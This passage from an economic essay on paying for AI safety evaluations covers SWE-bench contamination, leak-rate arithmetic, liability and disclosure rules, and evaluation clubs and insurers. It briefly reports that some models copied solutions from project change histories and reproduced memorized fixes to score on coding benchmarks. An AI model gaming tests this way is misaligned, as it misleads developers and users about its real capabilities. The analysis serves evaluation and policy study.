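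Suppose φ is 1 for a new, secret question. If z rises to 0.4, the question keeps 60% of its value. If models also improve enough to halve φ, it keeps only 30%. With perfect secrecy it would still have kept only 50%, so an evaluator has to keep writing new questions even if the old ones never leak.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier set. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers were involved. It became standard for AI developers to report a score on the set when they released a model.

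In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, so they rejected correct fixes that didn't use it. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

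The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies the 59.4% fault rate to the whole test, but that rate covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but it is still higher than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated.

Apart from those faults, OpenAI found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems and their solutions came from public code, which many developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

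GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter missing from the problem description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a particular version of the software. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, though it didn't estimate how many points the exposure added.

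OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it for a public dashboard, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In eight months, the top score on the test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

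The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

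One remedy is to keep the questions secret, and OpenAI now favours privately written tests, although they take more resources. Secrecy may not help with every test. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 13 tests, and measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served its users. Making the tests private narrowed the gap on ten tests and widened it on three.

In the simulation, a private test rewards a slightly different mix of skills from the public version. The private version of a clinical test, for example, gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the developers had already worked hard on. Scores rose, but the models were no more useful to the people who needed them. Dave and colleagues chose each test's mix of skills, so they offer the result as a hypothesis to check on real leaderboards. The simulated developers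 also learn from their scores what a private test rewards, so the test becomes less secret even if nobody leaks a question.

Secret test questions are harder for outsiders to check. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping the current questions secret while publishing the method, the evaluators' credentials and the checks for contamination. An evaluator can publish a score without the questions, so making a finding public need not spoil the test.

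### How quickly findings expire

According to Gangwar, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October, so an evaluator who began a two-month study of GPT-6 Astra on its release date would have expected to finish after the next version came out.

Alarming findings tend to stay relevant longer than reassuring ones. If a model can break into a company's network unaided, its successor probably can too, although newer models do worse on some tasks. But if a model can't, nobody can safely assume that the next one can't either. The reassuring findings, which a developer would most like to show its customers, therefore need renewing most often.

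A finding that isn't about a particular model can stay relevant much longer. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are in the mathematics of the affected cryptography, so they will matter until people stop relying on it, however many new models come out.

### How much leaking a seller can survive

Suppose an independent seller carries out the earlier $6 million study, which is worth $2 million to each of five developers, and then offers the finding to them one at a time for $2 million each. Each sale has a probability q of leaking the finding to everyone, after which nobody else pays.

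The first developer always pays. The second pays only if the first sale didn't leak, which has a probability of 1 − q. The third pays only if neither earlier sale leaked, and so on. In millions of dollars, the expected revenue is

R = 2 × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + (1 − q)⁴]

Without leaks, the seller takes in $10 million. To cover the $6 million cost, the sum in the brackets must be at least 3, which requires q to be below about 26%. Even at 26%, the seller has a 45% chance of making at most two sales and so losing at least $2 million.

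This is also optimistic, because it assumes that developers pay the full $2 million as soon as the seller approaches them. A developer that expects leaks might prefer to wait for a free copy. The last developer has no later sales to wait for, but the first has four, any of which might leak. If q is 26%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will. If a free copy would be just as useful, the first developer should pay no more than 30% of $2 million, or $0.6 million.

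If every developer reasons this way and expects the others to buy, the expected revenue becomes

R = 10 × (1 − q)⁴

The seller can collect the full $2 million from any one developer only if the finding stays secret through the sales to the other four. If the finding leaks before a developer's turn, that developer pays nothing, and the chance of a later leak lowers what the developer will pay. This reduces the break-even leak rate to about 12%.

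| Chance that each sale leaks | Expected revenue if developers pay at once | Expected revenue if developers are willing to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 10% | $8.2 million | $6.6 million |
| 12% | $7.9 million | $6.0 million |
| 20% | $6.7 million | $4.1 million |
| 26% | $6.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 50% | $3.9 million | $0.6 million |

Suppose the finding also loses 10% of its value every month as newer models come out. If developers pay immediately and each sale takes a month to arrange, every (1 − q) in the first formula becomes 0.9 × (1 − q), and the break-even leak rate falls from 26% to 18%. With two months between sales, it falls to 8%. With three months, the seller can expect only $5.9 million even if nothing leaks, and shouldn't start the study. The loss of value does help the seller in one way, because developers have less reason to wait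 for a free copy that will be out of date.

Nobody seems to have measured q for safety findings. If the details of a finding took a year to leak on average, as in Mansfield's survey, and were equally likely to leak at any time, the chance of a leak would be about 8% a month. A seller who made one sale a month could tolerate that if the finding kept its value. But the true figure is probably higher, because a safety finding may fit into one sentence, while a new industrial process takes longer to explain.

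Leaks are most damaging when a study needs several buyers to cover its cost. If the same study cost $1.5 million and developers paid immediately, the first sale would cover it even if the findings then leaked.

### When a leak does no damage

A leak doesn't discourage a payer whose own use of the finding justifies the whole cost. OpenAI uses its test results in deciding which models to release, so it had good reason to check whether the tests worked, even though every rival could read the answer. It may even have gained from the publicity. The Decoder suggests that the February audit may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals' models look better than they are. The cryptography findings were also useful to the companies that made them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to newer standards several years from now, but they aim to finish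 in the first half of 2027 instead.

Leaks also matter less when a finding concerns only one company's model, because rivals have little use for it. Attackers might learn a lot from a finding about a gap in a safeguard, so the company has good reason to keep it secret until it has closed the gap, but that risk is not a reason to refuse to pay for the finding. It isn't always clear whether a finding concerns only one model. Any developer that trains its models to be more persistent might run into the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it looked specific to that model.

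Some producers want their findings to spread because they earn a reputation from them. Scientists get credit for being first with a result, and have to publish to claim it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how fast ideas travel through the US economy. Science most often took 3.3 years to spread from one firm to another, compared with 4.8 years for technology from the same firms. The faster spread doesn't hurt people whose reward is credit, as long as others know whose work it was.

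Credit doesn't pay for computing, though, so someone still has to fund it. Credit also goes mostly to whoever reports a result first, so a group that repeats an expensive test to confirm someone else's result can expect much less of it.

### Which findings leak fastest

The three main kinds of product leak at very different speeds. The times below are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Product | Likely time to leak | Main route | What ends its value |
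| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a capability test | Days to months | An announcement, a delayed release or a rival's own test | A new model |
| Audit of one company | Days for a published conclusion, much longer for the evidence | A published summary | Changes to the company's models or safeguards |
| Testing method | A year or more, unless the evaluator publishes it | Staff moves and talk between specialists | Models that outgrow the test |

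Capability test results leak fastest because they are short and useful to many people, and because rivals can often run a similar test. They also go out of date quickly. A seller therefore has little time to find several buyers and is unlikely to keep the results from those who refuse to pay.

An audit's conclusion can spread just as fast, but the evidence behind it usually stays inside the company, often because a contract restricts what the auditor can publish. Rivals also have less use for an audit's findings. Leaks to customers, insurers and investors matter more, because these groups might otherwise have paid to see the conclusion.

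Methods leak slowly because learning how to do something takes a rival longer than reading an answer. The December announcement revealed in a day that the cryptographic weaknesses existed, while the methods for finding them remained secret. Methods can also stay useful longer than results, since an evaluator can apply the same method to several generations of models.

An evaluator whose results leak immediately may still earn a living from its method by charging developers to test their next models. It doesn't need to keep the results secret, as long as developers want to know them.

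## Who gains from a finding, and why a developer may prefer not to know

Developers often want to know what a test would show, but a finding can also lead to repair costs, a delayed release or a lawsuit. Other people may want the same finding for reasons that have little to do with safety. Developers and others may therefore be willing to pay far more or far less for a finding than it is worth to society.

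### When information is worth more to its owner than to society

Free riding leads people to spend too little on research, but *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an opposing incentive. Someone who learns a fact before everyone else can profit by trading on it, and that profit can come entirely from other people's losses.

His example is an economy whose only good is corn. Everyone has 100 units now. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the year is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn, each of which pays out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and one for a bad year costs 0.5.

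Suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. They sell their 80 bad-year claims, which they know to be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn and use the corn to buy 133 more good-year claims. They will then have 333 units next year instead of 200, at their neighbours' expense. If everyone had learned the news at once, nobody would have bought the bad-year claims, and each person would still have had 200 units. Each person would therefore pay a lot to be the only one who knows, even though the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news.

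Public news becomes useful once people can act on it. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of today's corn to plant either a crop that yields 25 extra units in a good year or one that yields 24 in a bad year. At the original prices, the bad-year crop looks better because it is worth 12 units of today's corn, while the good-year crop is worth only 7.5. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they will all plant the good-year crop instead. But a person who alone knows this will still plant the bad-year crop, because they can sell claims on it to people who don't know. After placing their bets, they have a good reason to tell everyone, since prices will then move in their favour.

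Disagreement can make the overspending worse. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, which is less than the race costs. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will split the cost, so society spends $100 on information worth $5.

These are cases of what Hirshleifer calls foreknowledge, which is early news of something that time will reveal anyway. He reached no general verdict on finding something that would stay hidden if nobody looked, which he calls "discovery". Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years failing to enforce the patent, but he could also have speculated on cotton or the land that grew it. Profits from speculation might overpay an inventor or fall well short, because they have no fixed relation to how useful the invention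 is.

### Which findings attract too much money

Early news that a developer is about to hold back a model fits the corn example well. An investor who hears it a week before everyone else can sell the company's shares, but the public would have learned it anyway, and the model is held back either way. Leaderboards partly resemble the horse race, since several developers may each expect to come first. They are worth more than Hirshleifer's race because they help customers choose, but we shouldn't take the money spent on them as a measure of their value for safety.

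Finding a flaw in a rival's model benefits society if customers move to a safer product. But if the product they move to has the same flaw and nobody has looked for it, the finding only moves sales from one company to another.

Early news of an accident is much more valuable than early news of the harvest, because someone may be able to prevent the accident. Yet the people who would be hurt often have no dealings with the developer and don't know they are at risk, so they won't pay for the warning. It is also hard to find someone to pay for research into widely used training methods, since it gives nobody much to trade on. We should expect both kinds of finding to be scarce, even while investors and rivals overspend on getting other news early.

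### Why a developer might refuse a free test

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a fault. The fault would cost $10 million to repair and, if nobody repaired it, would do $100 million of harm to people outside the company. On average, testing and repairing cost $1 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $3 million and prevent 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million of harm, so society should want the test.

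The developer compares the $3 million with the part of the harm that it expects to bear itself, through lawsuits, fines and lost sales. If that share is s, it tests only if

20 × s ≥ 3

which means that it must expect to bear at least 15% of the harm.

A developer that already knows about the fault will repair it if its share of the $100 million is more than the $10 million repair, so its share must exceed 10%. If its share is between 10% and 15%, the developer would fix the fault if someone told it, but won't pay to find out. A donor who paid the $1 million could then prevent $20 million of harm. If the developer's share is below 10%, the donor's money would achieve nothing by itself, because the developer would leave the fault in place.

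A developer may refuse even a free test if knowing about a fault would make its legal position worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that would cause $100 million of harm and take $10 million to repair. The developer would bear 5% of the harm if it didn't know about the fault, but 50% if it knew and ignored it. Without the test, it pays 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million on average. If the test finds the fault, the developer will choose the $10 million repair over $50 million in damages, so taking the test costs it 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million on average. It would therefore pay up to $1 million to avoid finding out.

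Economists call it strategic ignorance when a company chooses not to find out about faults in its products. Punishing companies for ignoring known faults is sensible and gets those faults repaired. But if the law is lenient about faults a company could easily have found, the punishment also gives the company a reason not to look.

### Liability and the incentive to learn

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines which liability rules give people the right incentive to find out about risks. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. The developer in the example would then compare $3 million with the full $20 million, which is also the right comparison for society, and run the test. Shavell reached the same result with Louis Kaplow in another 1992 paper, according to *Liability, Insurance and the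 Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Neither 1992 paper considers insurance, and the result applies to companies that care only about average costs.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. If the court asks only whether the developer responded properly to what it knew, ignorance is a good defence. But if the court asks whether a sensible developer would have run the test, the developer will run it, because skipping it would mean $20 million in expected damages.

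Kaplow and Shavell argue that a negligence rule can even make people too keen to learn about risks, because anyone who takes the required care escapes liability for the remaining harm. Suppose the repair prevents only $80 million of the $100 million in harm. If a court judges the developer by the actual danger, regardless of what the developer knew, the developer would pay the full $100 million if it left the fault alone and nothing if it made the repair. Learning about the fault is then worth 0.2 × (100 − 10) = $18 million to the developer but only 0.2 × (80 − 10) = $14 million to society, so the developer would pay $16 million for a test that costs more than it is worth to society.

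For AI, the opposite problem seems much more likely. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the usual rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Both kinds of liability are also weaker in practice than in principle because, as Shavell notes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, victims may not sue and the company may not be able to pay in full. If the developer has a 30% chance of having to pay and could then cover only half the damages, it bears on average just 15% of the harm, which is right at the threshold. A company with $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can't bear more than 10% of it, even if it is certain to lose in court. Regulators, however, know too little about the risks, so Shavell concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation.

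Insurance can further weaken the motive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that companies may prefer to go without information even when it is free. Suppose the repair costs $95 million instead of $10 million, and an untested developer can insure itself against the whole loss for $20 million. If it takes a free test instead, it has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of needing a $95 million repair, which no insurer will cover once the fault is known. The average cost is $19 million, a little less than the premium, but a cautious company might prefer to pay a certain $20 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of learning that you are a bad risk "classification risk". It matters most when a repair costs nearly as much as the harm, and hardly at all in the original example.

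### When silence counts as bad news

Customers might get developers to disclose their results without help from the courts. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who knows and can prove a product's quality will find it very hard to stay silent.

Suppose ten developers each have a model, and a customer who knew how safe the models were would value them at $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $100 million. If all ten developers stay silent, the customer offers each of them the average, $55 million. The five with models worth more than that publish their results. The customer can now work out that the remaining models are worth $30 million on average, so the developers at $40 million and $50 million publish too. The average falls to $20 million, so the developer at $30 million publishes. That lowers the average to $15 million, and the developer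 at $20 million publishes as well. Only the developer with the least valuable model is still silent, and the customer can infer that its model is worth $10 million. Economists call this process unraveling.

Unraveling works only if the customer knows that the developers have results to publish. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having tested its model, and the customer can't tell which ones have. A model with no published results is then worth about $46 million on average. A developer that has tested its model and found it to be worth $40 million or less can publish nothing, pass as untested, and collect $46 million. Unraveling also stops early if publishing is expensive, and it fails if customers can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

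A more basic problem is that customers may not care about the most dangerous capabilities. A company choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay less for one that could help a stranger build a weapon. Unraveling may lead developers to disclose results about reliability or data leaks, where failures hurt the customer, but we shouldn't expect it to lead them to disclose much about harms to third parties.

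### When compulsory disclosure discourages testing

Requiring developers to publish what they find, the obvious remedy, can leave the public knowing less. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that disclosure rules can have this effect.

Suppose customers would pay $50 million for a model they know to be sound and nothing for one they know to be faulty. There is an 80% chance that the model is sound, and a test costs $1 million. Without a disclosure law, customers can't tell whether a silent developer has skipped the test or hidden a bad result. If they paid a silent developer the average value of $40 million, it could test in secret and publish only good results. So they assume a silent developer's model is faulty, and the developer has to test and publish to sell it. On average it earns 0.8 × 50 − 1 = $39 million.

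Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result. Customers then know that a developer who publishes nothing hasn't tested, so they pay $40 million, the average value of an untested model. The developer is $1 million better off without the test, and nobody learns whether the model is sound.

Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell reached a similar conclusion in 2012, in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Compulsory disclosure is better if companies' knowledge is fixed. But companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad results to themselves, and this extra knowledge can outweigh the benefit of compulsory disclosure. The same is true under negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, since a company that pays for all the harm gains nothing by hiding the risk.

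Both arguments apply only if the developer can skip the test. A law that requires the test and publication of the results, as Illinois will with audits, removes that option. This answers the objection for tests that a regulator can describe precisely and check.

A testing requirement works less well if the developer can choose how hard to look. Suppose a superficial version of the $1 million test costs $0.2 million and finds the fault, if there is one, only a quarter of the time. The law makes the developer repair whatever it finds, and the developer bears 5% of any harm that remains. The full test and the repairs it leads to cost $3 million on average. The superficial test leaves $15 million of expected harm, so the developer spends an average of $0.7 million on testing and repairs and $0.75 million on its share of the harm, or $1.45 million in all. It therefore chooses the superficial test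 and leaves others exposed to most of the remaining harm. It would have to bear just over 15% of the harm before it chose the full test, almost the same share as when testing was voluntary. A cyber test with a small token budget could have the same effect and still produce a genuine result to publish.

A regulator also cannot require a test that nobody has thought of. Exploratory research will therefore stay voluntary, and a duty to publish everything it finds could still discourage it. A law could require publication for specified tests and accept confidential reports on the rest, although the public would then have to trust whoever received them. Someone must also have the power to order repairs, because a developer that bears only 5% of the harm can pass every procedural check and publish the fault without fixing it.

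### Testing on a limited number of users

Some harms appear only when many people use an AI system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator that can require beta testing, in which a developer first releases a system to a limited group. The results are public, and the developer can withdraw the system afterwards.

In their model, each user benefits from the system but adds a little to the harm that everyone suffers. Suppose the population is one million and the system is worth $100 to each user. If each user causes two hundredths of a cent of expected harm to every member of the population, the total expected harm from each user is $200, and society is better off without a general release. But a developer that suffers only as much as one ordinary person weighs just two hundredths of a cent of harm against the $100 benefit, and releases the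 system to everybody.

If the developer fears enough harm to itself, it will start with a beta test. The chance that a test on n people produces an answer is (n/κ)^α, where κ (kappa) is the number of people needed to be certain of one and α is between zero and one. The best number of people is

n = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population, and Λ (lambda) is the expected gain from acting on the answer, divided by the immediate cost of adding one more user. Suppose κ is 100,000 and α is one half. If Λ is 0.04 for society, the best test has 4,000 users and a 20% chance of producing an answer. The developer ignores most of the harm to others, so its Λ is higher. If it is 0.1, the developer chooses 25,000 users. That raises the chance of an answer to 50%, but exposes more people than the information is worth.

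The developer with the $1 million test did too little testing, but this one does too much because its beta test is a small release with paying users, and other people bear most of any harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out fixed testing costs. They note that with such costs, developers would neither test nor release some systems. Their results therefore apply to decisions about exposing the public, and are little help in predicting whether a developer will buy an expensive laboratory test.

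They also find that making developers pay for all the harm they cause works only if developers and the regulator agree about the risks. An optimistic developer expects to pay less, so it releases too much. In the earlier example, the true chance of a fault is 20%, and a fully liable developer would still test unless it believed the chance was below about 1.1%. If it expected to pay for only half the harm, it would skip the test at any estimate below 2.5%. A developer must therefore be very optimistic to skip the test under full liability, but less so as liability weakens. A tax on expected harm could correct for a developer's optimism if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

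The model's solution has two stages. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the number of users, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This produces the best outcome whatever the developer believes. When a release can't be reversed, as with an AI system whose weights anyone can download, the regulator can only approve or forbid it at the start.

Earlier versions of the paper were less confident. In the first, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient. In a September 2024 revision, they found that even the two together could leave developers building systems that were more or less innovative than society would want. The 2026 model starts with a system that the developer has already designed, so that problem can't arise. It also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so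 the regulator's decision counts as right even if its alarm is mistaken. Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) also warned that testing and approval on a global scale would need large public investment in computing and expertise.

Developers sometimes limit a release without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the kind of test they mean.

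### Findings that are dangerous to publish

A finding can be worth producing and still do harm if it is published. Suppose publishing the details of a way around a safeguard would help defenders prevent $30 million of harm but help attackers cause another $50 million. Society would be $20 million worse off. The research may still be very valuable if the developer can fix the safeguard without publishing the details. Attackers might pay well for the same details. This case is more extreme than Hirshleifer's, because the information is valuable to its buyer and harmful to everyone else.

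It is often enough to delay publication until the weakness is repaired, or to disclose the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Delay works badly when thousands of other organisations have to make the repair themselves, because they need to know about the weakness first. Secrecy also gives developers an excuse to withhold embarrassing findings. If some results are withheld for good reasons, readers can't assume that silence means bad news, because outsiders can't easily tell an embarrassing finding from a dangerous one. An evaluator who has seen the full result could help by confirming why part of it is missing, provided that the developer can't choose a compliant evaluator.

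Publication may change how many risks rivals take, as well as prompting them to speed up. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, competitors who know one another's capabilities can take more risks than competitors who know only their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. It models two competitors who each choose how much performance to give up for safety. They compete less and can be more careful if they learn that they are far apart, but they give up safety for performance if they learn that they are close.

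In Armstrong's model, any lead guarantees victory, so two close competitors have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Emery and colleagues find that when luck plays a larger part, competitors gain less by cutting corners, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. They also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's system can cause a disaster too, partly because each competitor then relies on the other's safety work.

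A detailed capability score may show rivals who is ahead, while a finding about whether a safeguard works reveals little about that. Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be, so the risk of revealing one is a weak reason to keep all capability results secret. It is a better reason to choose carefully which results to publish.

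## Selling findings to subscribers, insurers and investors

A developer may prefer not to know what a test would show, but others have a financial stake in the result. They include businesses choosing a model, insurers pricing a policy and investors holding the developer's shares. To sell to them, an evaluator has to convince them that a finding they haven't seen is worth buying, then keep it from everyone else long enough to get paid.

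### Buying something unseen

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic account of the first problem. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Arrow suggested that they might judge its worth by the average value of similar information they had bought before.

When buyers can't tell thorough safety studies from superficial ones, the thorough ones can disappear from the market. Suppose a thorough study costs $1.5 million and is worth $3 million to a buyer, while a superficial one costs $0.2 million and is worth $0.4 million. If one study in three is thorough, the average study is worth about $1.27 million, so a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than that. Thorough evaluators lose money at that price and stop, and the buyer then pays at most $0.4 million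 for the superficial studies that remain. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the same process continuing until only worthless information is left on the market.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that buyers can know how relevant a piece of information is before they see it. They may still doubt whether the seller can find the answer and will report it honestly. An insurer, for example, can work out how it would act depending on whether a model can break into a company network unaided. It can then order the test at an agreed price from an evaluator with a good record.

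This works for commissioned tests but helps less when a researcher finds a flaw nobody was looking for, because naming the training method at fault already reveals much of the discovery.

The law offers sellers only limited protection. Copyright covers the wording of a report but not the facts in it. A contract can forbid a customer from sharing a finding, but it doesn't bind anyone who hears it from that customer. Arrow thought no legal protection could make information fully private property, partly because using it productively reveals some of it.

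### Letting software look first

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace where buyers send AI agents to read the information on offer and decide what to buy. Unlike a person, an agent can then forget whatever it didn't buy. Buyers in the simulation got better results when their agents could inspect the information first, although the language models also showed biases that led to irrational choices.

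Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, point out that a seller can still mislead an agent that reads everything it is shown. In their example, the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. One finding would raise that estimate to 40%, but a second finding, which the seller also has, would then lower it to 20%. The first finding looks more valuable on its own, so the seller has a reason to withhold the second.

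They propose letting the agent go back to the market for advice before it buys. Other sellers can then offer the missing context, and the agent keeps any advice it has paid for to use in later decisions. They prove that, before knowing what sellers will offer, a buyer can expect to do at least as well this way as under any other procedure that uses such advice only after paying for it. They have also built a working server and suggest product inspections by private laboratories as one use.

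The researchers who proposed the method say it doesn't suit information that sellers have to produce at great expense in response to a request. That excludes most new safety evaluations, though an evaluator could still offer a finished study this way. The seller would have to trust that the buyer's agent really forgets what it doesn't buy. The agent's bid can also reveal information. If a developer's agent wants to spend $2 million on a finding about the developer's own model, the developer learns that something is probably wrong before paying. The software also doesn't stop a buyer from sharing the finding after the sale, so the seller still needs the chance of a leak to be low.

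### Subscriptions, clubs and head starts

The simplest way to keep a finding excludable is to send it only to people who pay. Economists call such a finding a club good, because one member's use leaves no less for the others and the club can exclude outsiders. Insurers have long used such clubs. The Insurance Services Office, for example, scores American communities' fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5, and property insurers use the scores to set prices. In 2021, large cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, which pools their data and gives members the analysis. Both examples come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. AI developers have a similar club in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying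 capabilities.

A club can stop free riding by those it can exclude. In the earlier example, each of the five developers did best by letting the other four pay for the $6 million study, since the results would be public anyway. If only members see the results, each developer has a reason to join the other four, because it pays $1.2 million for something worth $2 million and gets nothing if it stays out.

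But the club also excludes users it could serve at almost no extra cost. Arrow held that information, once it exists, should be free apart from the cost of sending it, and that sellers who succeed in charging for it leave it underused. Suppose 200 hospitals, universities and small insurers would each get $20,000 of benefit from the study. If the seller charges $20,000, all 205 customers buy and it takes in $4.1 million, which doesn't cover the cost of the study. If it charges $2 million, only the five developers buy, but it takes in $10 million. The seller therefore picks the higher price, and the 200 smaller users lose a total of $4 million in benefit. Discounts for small users would help, but those users might pass their copies to a developer.

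Selling a head start does less damage. The Zero Day Initiative, which the security company Trend Micro runs, buys reports of software flaws from researchers and tells the software's maker. Trend Micro's customers get a filter that blocks attacks on the flaw before the details become public. Because the filter protects them without revealing how the attack works, this is also a good model for findings that are dangerous to publish.

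If the $6 million study stays useful for a year and its value builds up evenly, each month of exclusive access is worth a twelfth of $2 million to each of the five developers. Together they would pay $6 million for a head start of 7.2 months, if nothing leaks and the seller can charge them the full value. The public would lose $24 million of the year's $40 million benefit by waiting that long, but it would still gain $16 million from a study that might otherwise not exist.

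An evaluator can also give its results away and sell something harder to copy. Artificial Analysis publishes its model rankings for free and sells businesses more detailed research. An evaluator with a private test set can publish its scores and charge for the next test, and a consultant can charge clients for help applying a finding to their own systems. These businesses depend on free results to attract customers, but they also have a reason to leave out the parts customers would pay for. A hospital that can't afford the consultant gets the ranking but has to work out how to apply it to its own systems.

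### Why bond raters stopped charging investors

Bond-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, earned their income from subscriptions for about sixty years. John Moody published the first public ratings, mostly of railroad bonds, in 1909. His firm and its later rivals sold manuals of ratings to investors, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Moody's switched in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974.

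The timing only loosely fits a popular explanation for why rating agencies stopped charging investors, which is that fewer investors would buy a manual once they could cheaply photocopy a friend's. Xerox had been selling its first successful office copier for about ten years before Moody's changed, and Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for another four years, although every large office had copiers by then. Egan-Jones, a rating agency founded in the 1990s, built its business on subscriptions even though copying had become far easier.

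The photocopier also doesn't explain why issuers agreed to start paying, only why investors might have stopped. One possible reason is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in June 1970, which frightened investors and made borrowers more eager to prove that they were sound. Another is regulation. In 1936 the US bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. An issuer that wanted to sell to these institutions needed a good rating, whoever paid for it. But the 1936 rule can't explain why the change came 34 years later, and the Securities and Exchange Commission didn't give the main agencies official status until 1975, too late to have caused it.

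The economist Lawrence White reviewed these explanations in 2010 and found that nobody had settled the question. Most plausibly, several causes combined. Copying may have weakened one source of income while regulation and the Penn Central shock strengthened another.

Charging issuers gave the agencies a reason to inflate their ratings, but it also let every investor see the ratings for free. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, compare the two arrangements in a model and find that charging investors is efficient if the agency can prevent free riding, but produces too little information if it can't. AI safety findings are even easier to pass on than a manual, so an evaluator that relies on subscribers should expect the same problem. A law that requires developers to hire auditors, as Illinois's will, gives developers a reason to pay, much as the bank rules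 did for bond issuers.

### What insurers gain from a test

An insurer pays for its customers' losses, so it wants to know how likely those losses are. It might have 100 applicants who each want $50 million of cover. Half have a 1% chance of a total loss in the coming year and half have a 3% chance, so their expected losses are $0.5 million and $1.5 million. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone the average, $1 million. The safer applicants know they are overpaying and leave, and the insurer loses an average of $0.5 million on each of the 50 who stay, a total of $25 million. Testing all 100 applicants at $50,000 each would cost $5 million and let the insurer charge each group a price that matches its risk.

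But if rivals could see the results, they could offer the safer applicants the same price without paying for any tests. The insurer therefore has a good reason to keep the results private, even though other people could use them to choose a safer product. Trout and colleagues report that insurers in new markets usually guard their data. They add that US antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data, so the main obstacle is competition.

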